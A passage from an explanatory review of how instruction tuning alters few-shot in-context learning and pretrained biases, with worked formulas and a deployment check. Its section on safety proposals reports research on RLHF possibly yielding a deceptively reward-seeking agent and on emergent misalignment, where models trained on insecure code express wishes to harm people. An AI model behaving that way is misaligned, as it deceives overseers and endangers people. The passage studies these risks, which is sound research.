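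The balance between the two abilities can also shift before any tuning. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. A tuned model's behaviour may therefore depend partly on when its developer stopped pretraining, as the swings in OLMo3-32B's answers also suggest.

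### How closely real models follow Bayes' rule

Coin tosses make a good test of the theory because the correct probabilities are easy to calculate. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found that every model they tested began with a bias towards heads. Base models still gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% when told that the coin was unfair. Tuned models responded somewhat better, mainly when the prompt described a coin that always or never landed on heads. Showing the models a sequence of tosses worked much better than describing the coin, and as few as three tosses improved the predictions a lot.

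To study how the models revise their predictions, Gupta and colleagues used sequences in which the coin landed on heads 75% of the time for the first 50 tosses and 25% of the time for the next 50. The models updated their predictions roughly according to Bayes' rule, but gave more weight to recent tosses than the rule does.

The researchers described this with a discount $\gamma$. Each new toss multiplies the weight of everything before it by $\gamma$, so the total weight of a long sequence is

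$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

tosses. With $\gamma = 1$, the model would count every toss equally. The table gives the discount for the three models that they tested both with and without tuning, and what it implies about how many tosses the model effectively remembers.

| Model | Discount: base | Discount: tuned | Tosses remembered: base | Tosses remembered: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
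| Gemma 2 2B | 0.49 | 0.31 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 | 8.4 | 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 0.91 | 3.2 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that tuned models generally have shorter memories and switch more readily when given new evidence. This pattern holds for Gemma and Llama, but Mistral changed in the opposite direction, so these three pairs of models are too few to support a general rule.

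In the coin test, a short memory makes the model less stubborn, because its initial bias fades along with the old tosses. A short memory could instead make a model more stubborn if its preference for a familiar task persisted while the examples faded. With the invented weight of 4 to 1 and the tuned Llama's memory of 1.9 examples, the evidence would never exceed about 13 to 1, however long the prompt, and could not overcome a prior of 99 to 1. This is speculation, since nobody has shown that coin tosses and labelled reviews work alike. It would fit with Kossen and colleagues' finding that accuracy on flipped labels levels off, and it might also help explain why Ozelim and Zenil's tuned models abandoned correct answers more often than their base versions did.

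Changing the order of the examples is a simple way to test whether memory is the problem. If it is, disambiguating examples should have much more effect at the end of a prompt than at the beginning, and this difference should be larger in the tuned model.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) makes the strongest case against the Bayesian account. Suppose a model sees 50 tosses of a coin and then generates more tosses itself. The generated tosses contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian learner's probability of heads, averaged over many such continuations, should be the same for the last generated toss as for the first. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

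Most of the models passed when they wrote 25 further tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were common when they wrote 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed a test about symptoms and diseases written in ordinary language. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

They suggest that instruction tuning may be why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on coin tosses, but they had no matched pairs of models to test this, and GPT-3.5 did best on the bell-curve numbers. Tuning can't be the whole cause, since base models also break the rule.

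The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Gupta and colleagues say they don't claim the models are Bayesian internally, and a model that discounts older tosses already breaks the rule that order shouldn't matter. Both sets of results fit a learner that moves in the right direction by roughly the right amount but is affected by the order of the examples and drifts over long sequences. To compare a base model with its tuned version, the prior and the weight of evidence only need to describe behaviour in a given kind of prompt. Both models should see the same examples in the same order, because the estimates may not hold for a different order.

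### Evidence from inside the models

Researchers can't tell from a change in behaviour alone whether tuning altered the part of the model that processes the examples or added something that competes with it. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that represent a task when the prompt gives examples, and the parts that represent it when the prompt gives a written instruction.

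They worked with attention heads, components that move information from one position in a prompt to another. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the model on prompts for a task it can do, such as naming a country's capital, and record the average output of each head.
2. Run the model on prompts that don't reveal the task, because the labels are shuffled or an unrelated text replaces the instruction.
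3. Insert each head's recorded average into these uninformative prompts, one head at a time, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Add together the averages of the 20 heads with the largest effect. The sum is a function vector, and adding it to the model's internal activity can make the model do the task without being shown it.

The models used mostly different attention heads for examples and instructions. Of the top 20 heads for each, four were shared in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Llama 3.2 3B. These counts were the same in the base and tuned versions.

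Function vectors from instructions worked much better in the tuned models than in the base models, where those from examples already worked well. In the OLMo 2 family, whose developers released a version after each stage of training, supervised tuning and preference training both made the instruction vectors more effective, while the final stage, reinforcement learning, added little. Davidson and colleagues infer that post-training adds another way to identify a task and leaves the attention heads that process examples largely unchanged.

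If they are right, a tuned model may still extract the unusual rule from its examples but override it with a stronger preference from elsewhere in the network. That would help explain why a little extra training made Dierking and colleagues' models steerable again. It would also fit the GPT-3 results, in which instructions affected the tuned model far more than the base model.

The evidence that the example heads are unchanged is indirect, though. The researchers measured how similar the heads' activity was for examples and for instructions, and found no difference in this similarity between base and tuned versions, but both kinds of activity could have changed together. Their 50 tasks were also simple and unambiguous, and their main models had at most 8 billion weights. A more direct test would be to extract one vector for sentiment and another for source from clear prompts, then measure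 how strongly each appears when the same model reads ambiguous prompts, before and after tuning.

### Four explanations compared

The simplest explanation is that the tuning data contained similar tasks. Public tuning collections include many sentiment and entailment datasets with conventional labels, and davinci learned to choose between two features from only 272 prompts, so modest exposure can have a large effect. In Bayesian terms, exposure would raise the prior of the tasks in the data, and practice with few-shot prompts could also increase the weight given to examples. MetaICL is evidence against the narrowest version of this explanation, because the pairing of texts and labels still had little effect on it when Min and colleagues tested it on datasets that were not in its tuning data.

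More broadly, tuning may sharpen the prior towards familiar tasks in general, including those that appeared only in pretraining. This fits the higher odds for sentiment in the tuned GPT-3 model and Flan-PaLM's resistance to flipped labels. It is also one of three untested hypotheses that Sorensen and colleagues offer for the loss of steerability, along with too much training on tasks with a single right answer and overfitting to particular benchmarks. A sharper prior doesn't explain why tuned models did better on some tasks, such as AmbiBench and the number game.

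Training on single right answers may instead have made models overconfident. The best evidence is that Sorensen and colleagues found a higher loss after tuning in 117 of 144 comparisons on tasks with free-text answers, and a lower loss in only two. Falck and colleagues also found that GPT-3.5 was overconfident after seeing only a few coin tosses.

But overconfidence that only exaggerates the final probabilities doesn't change the model's top answers, so it doesn't change feature accuracy. It also wouldn't change how many examples a user needs. Suppose tuning squares all the odds in the invented example, so that a prior of 99 to 1 becomes 9,801 to 1 and each contrary example counts 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. It still takes four examples to reverse the preference. A user would need more only if the model became overconfident in the prior alone, which amounts to having a sharper prior.

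The remaining explanation is that the tuned model has an ability its base model lacked, whether from tuning or from different pretraining. This is the best explanation of davinci's results on entailment, where no prompt got the model far above chance. If a base model lacks the ability, more examples shouldn't help it, just as they didn't help Xie and colleagues' models with concepts missing from pretraining.

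On simple tasks, a lack of ability is a less likely explanation. Davidson and colleagues took instruction vectors from tuned models and added them to the matching base models, using prompts without examples or instructions. In three of the base models, accuracy rose almost to the level that the same vectors produced in the tuned versions. These models must already have been able to produce most of the answers and lacked only a signal about which task to do. In the Llama 3.2 models, the vectors had little effect or made accuracy slightly worse.

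Each pair of explanations makes different predictions about at least one experiment.

| Explanations | Observation that would separate them |
|---|---|
| Similar tasks or a sharper prior | Tune a model without any sentiment data, then give it the film and restaurant prompt. If it still moves towards sentiment, the effect isn't limited to tasks in the tuning data. |
| Similar tasks or overconfidence | Compare the top answers to ambiguous prompts before and after tuning. Similar tasks should change them for the tasks in the data, while overconfidence should change only the probabilities. |
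| Similar tasks or a new ability | Give the base model clear examples, natural labels and an instruction. If it can do the task, exposure probably changed its preference; if it stays at chance, it lacked the ability. |
| A sharper prior or overconfidence | Count the contrary examples needed to reverse the majority answer. A sharper prior raises the number, while overconfidence in the final answer leaves it the same. |
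| A sharper prior or a new ability | Give the base model more and more examples that fit only the conventional rule. A model that merely had a weaker preference for it should come to follow it; one without the ability should not. |
| Overconfidence or a new ability | Rescale the tuned model's probabilities so that they are well calibrated. This should remove most of its difference from the base model if the cause is overconfidence, but it can't remove a gain in accuracy. |

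More than one explanation can apply at once, and different results probably have different explanations. A missing ability explains davinci's results on entailment well but not the shift from source to sentiment, because davinci could follow either feature. Overconfidence explains much of the rise in loss on the World Values Survey but not Flan-PaLM's resistance to flipped labels, which appears in its top answers.

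The shift towards sentiment could come from similar tasks in the tuning data or from a generally sharper prior. These explanations are the hardest to tell apart, and doing so is impossible for text-davinci-002 because OpenAI has not published its tuning data. The separate versions of FLAN, each tuned without one type of task, suggest a way to test the explanations on another model. Researchers could give the film and restaurant prompt to a version tuned without sentiment tasks, a version tuned with them, and their shared base model. Comparing the results would show how much of the preference comes from sentiment data.

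## What the findings mean for relying on biases from pretraining

A handful of examples rarely specifies a task completely, yet people write few-shot prompts all the time and expect them to work. The argument for expecting this has three steps:

1. Pretraining on human text teaches a model the concepts that people use.
2. When the examples fit more than one rule, the model will therefore follow the rule that people would mean.
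3. A few examples are therefore enough.

The claim about concepts holds up fairly well. The inference from concepts to preferences is weaker, because a model can represent a feature without favouring it, and tuning can change which feature it favours. Si and colleagues argue more carefully that, with so few examples, in-context learning succeeds only if the model's bias happens to suit the task or something in the prompt imposes the right bias.

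### Support from earlier work

The best evidence that pretraining instils useful preferences comes from *Learning Which Features Matter* by Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020). They studied RoBERTa, an early language model that learns by filling in missing words. They pretrained twelve versions on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words.

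They then fine-tuned each version to classify sentences, using labels that matched both a linguistic feature and a surface feature. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and also had "the" somewhere before "a". They paired each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features, which gave 20 such tasks. The researchers first checked that a model could learn each feature from unambiguous data, and they excluded the results where it couldn't. Because of this check, their results are easier to interpret as preferences than davinci's results on entailment are.

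Most versions could use the linguistic features after fairly little pretraining, but nearly all still favoured the surface features. Only the public version consistently leaned towards the linguistic ones, and even it often adopted the surface feature. So learning to prefer the linguistic features took far more text than learning to use them.

More pretraining also made the models easier to correct. In a task that paired irregular past-tense verbs with title case, 10 contrary examples in 10,000 were enough for the public version to adopt the linguistic rule. The versions trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 to adopt it reliably.

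Lovering and colleagues (2021) offer a more general rule, which *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) summarises. A feature's influence on a fine-tuned model depends on how easily the model can extract it after pretraining and on how much evidence the fine-tuning data contains for it. This account of pretraining is less reassuring, since the feature a model extracts most easily may not be the one a user means.

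Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, found a different benefit. They let a model choose which examples a person should label next. The model is fine-tuned on a small labelled set, and the algorithm then requests labels for the inputs $x$ on which the model's top answer has the lowest probability, that is, those with the highest value of

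$$a(x) = -\max_y p(y \mid x).$$

One of the datasets contains photographs of landbirds and waterbirds, and 95% of the training photographs show the bird against the matching background. A model could sort most of them by either bird or background. The mismatched photographs show which of the two determines the label, and the pretrained models selected these for labeling far more often than random selection would. They needed only a fifth as many labels to reach the same accuracy as random selection. On three other datasets, random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels as the pretrained models did. Models without pretraining did no better choosing their own examples than with random selection, and sometimes did worse.

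This result supports relying less heavily on pretraining than the three-step argument does. Pretraining helped the models find the cases where the task was unclear, but a person still had to give the right answer. The result also may not apply to a chat model with examples in its prompt, because the models tested were image classifiers and a version of RoBERTa, all fine-tuned on the new labels. A tuned model that strongly prefers one reading of the task might be confident on exactly the cases a person should check.

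### Where the argument fails

All this earlier work concerns preferences at the end of pretraining, and hardly anyone deploys a model in that state. The GPT-3 comparison has confounds, but it shows two related models following different features in the same prompt. Flan-PaLM and PaLM had the same pretraining but responded differently to flipped labels. A developer who tests the base model and then deploys the tuned one has therefore tested the wrong model, and so has a researcher who uses a chat model to find out which preferences pretraining produces.

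A second problem with "the rule that people would mean" is that people mean different things. The public RoBERTa model that Warstadt and colleagues tested sorted sentences by grammar, even though the labels correlated perfectly with the word "the". Most people would call that a success, but it would be a failure for someone who wanted to find the sentences containing "the".

We can put rough numbers on this with the film and restaurant reviews. Suppose a share $q$ of users want to sort by sentiment and the rest want to sort by source. If a model follows sentiment in a share $a$ of the cases where the two features disagree, the share of those cases in which users get the answer they wanted is

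$$qa + (1-q)(1-a).$$

The tuned model's $a$, the rate at which it chose sentiment, was 92.4%, and the base model's was 56.1%. If nine in ten users want sentiment, the tuned model gives the wanted answer in 83.9% of these cases and the base model in 54.9%. If only one in ten wants sentiment, the figures are 16.1% and 45.1%. The stronger preference helps on average whenever more than half of users want the conventional reading. This is probably the usual situation and a good reason for developers to tune as they do.

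But the average doesn't show which users get the wrong answers. A user who wants to sort by source gets the intended answer in 7.6% of these cases. That user can fix the problem with a clear instruction or a few disambiguating examples, but only after noticing it.

### Does tuning add anything?

A defender of the three-step argument could reply that tuning is too slight a change to matter. Zhou and colleagues made the best-known case for this in *LIMA* (2023), which proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mostly teaches it which format to use with users. They showed that tuning on 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a strong instruction follower. Lin and colleagues later got a base model to follow instructions with a carefully designed prompt and no tuning.

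Critics have found tasks where tuning does more than this. According to *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), a model learns the style and format of a task within about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but its reasoning keeps improving with more examples. Tuned models also learned to use facts that postdate their pretraining data.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tries to measure how much of what tuning adds is superficial, defined as whatever a base model gains when training adjusts only its output layer. By this measure, much of what tuning adds is superficial, but the parts related to reasoning and integrating context are not. Integrating context matters most here because learning from examples in a prompt depends on it.

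Part of the disagreement comes from the vagueness of "knowledge" and "superficial". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, therefore define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a program $P$ that can use a model with weights $\theta$, this is

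$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

The program can contain a compressed prompt, compressed training examples or changes to the weights, so one scale covers all three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis. No one can calculate the true minimum, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it.

Some of these limits are very low. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the base model OLMo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, the set of maths word problems. The base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without adaptation. Reaching the best score could take a much longer program. The base version of OLMo3-7B needed about 5 million bits, while the tuned version gained little from programs longer than 10,000 bits.

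Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes good performance reachable and that post-training makes it far easier to reach. Their results also partly support the critics. The best GSM8K score they could get from SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, was 58.4% before post-training and 82.8% after it. Some of this gain may have come from GSM8K's training problems, which the developers had included in the post-training data, and a better search might have found a program that raised the base model's score.

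Neither side's evidence shows which rule a model follows when two fit the examples. Each benchmark has one scoring rule, so the researchers have already decided what the task is. Tuning can also be superficial in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' sense and still change the rule completely, because choosing between two features that a model already represents takes very little information. A one-sentence instruction switched text-davinci-002 from sentiment to source, so a few thousand tuning examples can do the same. Evidence that small changes redirect a pretrained model therefore gives us less reason to assume that its preferences survive tuning.

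Bigoulaeva and colleagues found that base and tuned models' scores correlate, but this doesn't justify that assumption either, because the scores can correlate even when the two models follow different rules.

### Safety proposals that build on pretraining

Some proposals for making AI systems safe rely on pretrained preferences. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world. A user would choose a prompt whose most likely continuation is trustworthy, such as a careful researcher's results. If the user only prompts a base model, without tuning it, the proposal depends on that model's pretrained preferences.

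Hubinger and colleagues also want to use tuning, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This works for their purposes if the tuned model is still a predictor with a condition built in, as if it always had a certain prompt. They call this the RLHF conditioning hypothesis and consider it "plausible, but uncertain". They worry that training could instead produce an agent that pursues reward, perhaps deceptively.

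Their main theoretical support is a result by Korbak and colleagues about reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. At the optimum, such training amounts to a Bayesian update with the pretrained model as the prior. Even in this ideal case, training preserves the pretrained odds between two answers only if they earn the same reward. A difference in reward shifts the odds in the way described earlier for one-sided training.

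Real training also departs from an ideal Bayesian update. Hubinger and colleagues point to mode collapse, where a model trained by reinforcement learning settles on one well-rewarded way of answering and neglects others that are just as good, which an ideal update would keep. They take this as a sign that there could be other differences, some more troubling. They suggest mixing pretraining text into the tuning, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, to help keep the model a general predictor.

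The reward can also be ambiguous in the same way as a set of demonstrations. Training a model to be helpful might condition it on "this is a very helpful AI", but "this is an AI pretending to be helpful" fits the same rewards. Hubinger and colleagues say this problem remains even if the conditioning hypothesis is true. The condition that training selects then depends on the pretrained prior, and nobody has a reliable way to predict it.

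In related work at Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many kinds of character, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a training example is evidence about what sort of character would give the response it contains.

They use this to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts to express a wish to harm people. Insecure code fits a malicious character better than a competent and honest one. If the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, the broader change doesn't appear, because an obliging assistant would also write it on request. The request affects what the model learns in much the same way as a disambiguating demonstration.

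There is good evidence that some of what a model learns in pretraining survives post-training. Marks and colleagues cite studies in which a base model's internal features still represented similar concepts after post-training. One direction in a model's internal activity that marks Assistant-like behaviour was already present in the base model.

One of their own tests, however, indicates that tuning can shift a model's predictions toward outcomes it prefers, even outside the Assistant's replies. The prompt was an unfinished user message saying that a coin toss would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to choose and one that it tends to avoid. It broke off just before the result. In one version, where heads led to the preferred task, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions, which also varied which side led to the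 preferred task, it gave a much higher probability to the preferred outcome, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

Marks and colleagues therefore think the view that fine-tuning is just conditioning is somewhat too strong. They also expect the case for treating post-training as mere elicitation to weaken as developers do more post-training. However, they hadn't noticed their model's predictions getting worse during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

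Their proposal therefore only needs the base model's preferences to have an effect during tuning, when several characters fit the training examples and associations learned in pretraining determine which one the model adopts. Someone writing a few-shot prompt for a finished model needs those preferences to survive tuning, a stronger requirement that the evidence supports less well.

The outcome of tuning depends on the starting model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60. It also cites earlier work that found no emergent misalignment in Qwen3-32B after similar training. The correlation may only mean that some models are more sensitive to any fine-tuning, and it doesn't come from comparing base models with their tuned versions. But it is a reason not to assume that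 a result on one starting model will hold for another.

### What a wrong preference costs

For most developers, the practical question is how many errors a wrong preference will cause. Suppose the intended feature and a rival disagree in a share $d$ of real cases, and the model is right wherever they agree. If its feature accuracy for the intended feature is $a$, its error rate is

$$d(1-a).$$

The next table uses the average feature accuracies on entailment, 31.9% for davinci and 66.1% for text-davinci-002.

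| Share of cases where the features disagree | Error rate at 31.9% | Error rate at 66.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 20.4% | 10.2% |

The 0% row is the dangerous one because its test set comes from the same source as the demonstrations. If every positive review in that source is a film review, both models get a perfect score, and a larger test set of the same kind would not reveal the problem.

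The overall error rate also understates the harm to the people affected. At 10% disagreement, the overall error rate is only 3.4%, but the model gets about a third of the disagreeing cases wrong, and these may all come from one group of customers.

Real models also make mistakes where the features agree. If accuracy on those cases is $c$, the error rate becomes

$$(1-d)(1-c) + d(1-a).$$

If $c$ is 98%, both models would have a 2% error rate on the usual test set. With 10% disagreement in real use, their error rates would be 8.6% and 5.2%.

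### A check for the model that will be deployed

A developer can measure $a$ and $c$ directly without access to the base model or the tuning data. Take a company that wants a model to mark support messages as urgent, and whose urgent examples all happen to come from business customers:

1. **List the rivals.** Look for other features that predict the labels in the demonstrations. Here, customer type is one, and message length may be another. Include the label that a standard dataset of such texts would have.
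2. **Collect cases that separate them.** For each rival, find or write about 100 cases where it disagrees with the intended feature, half in each direction: urgent messages from private customers and routine ones from businesses. Add cases where the two agree.
3. **Run the real prompt on the real model.** Use the exact model version, instruction and layout planned for deployment, with several selections and orders of demonstrations.
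4. **Calculate the cost.** Measure accuracy on the disagreeing and agreeing cases separately, estimate from a sample of real messages how often the features disagree, and put the three numbers into the formula.
5. **Correct and repeat.** If the error rate is too high, name the intended feature in the instruction or add disambiguating demonstrations, then run the test again on cases that the new prompt doesn't contain.

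A hundred cases where the features disagree are enough for a rough answer. With that many, chance can move a score near 50% by about ten points. But if the features disagree in only 10% of real cases, that difference changes the overall error rate by only one point. If the score stays near 50% even when the prompt makes the task completely clear, the model probably can't do the task.

The check's main limitation is that it only covers rivals someone has thought of. The active learning results suggest that developers could partly address this by having people label the real messages on which the model is least certain. In that study, choosing examples this way turned up rare types of product review, even though nothing in the data marked them as rare. A model with a strong preference may be confidently wrong, so it would also make sense to label messages for which the model's answer changes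 when the developer swaps in different demonstrations.

The result applies only to the version tested. A new release may have different tuning even if its name and base model are the same, so the developer should keep the disagreeing cases and rerun them before switching.
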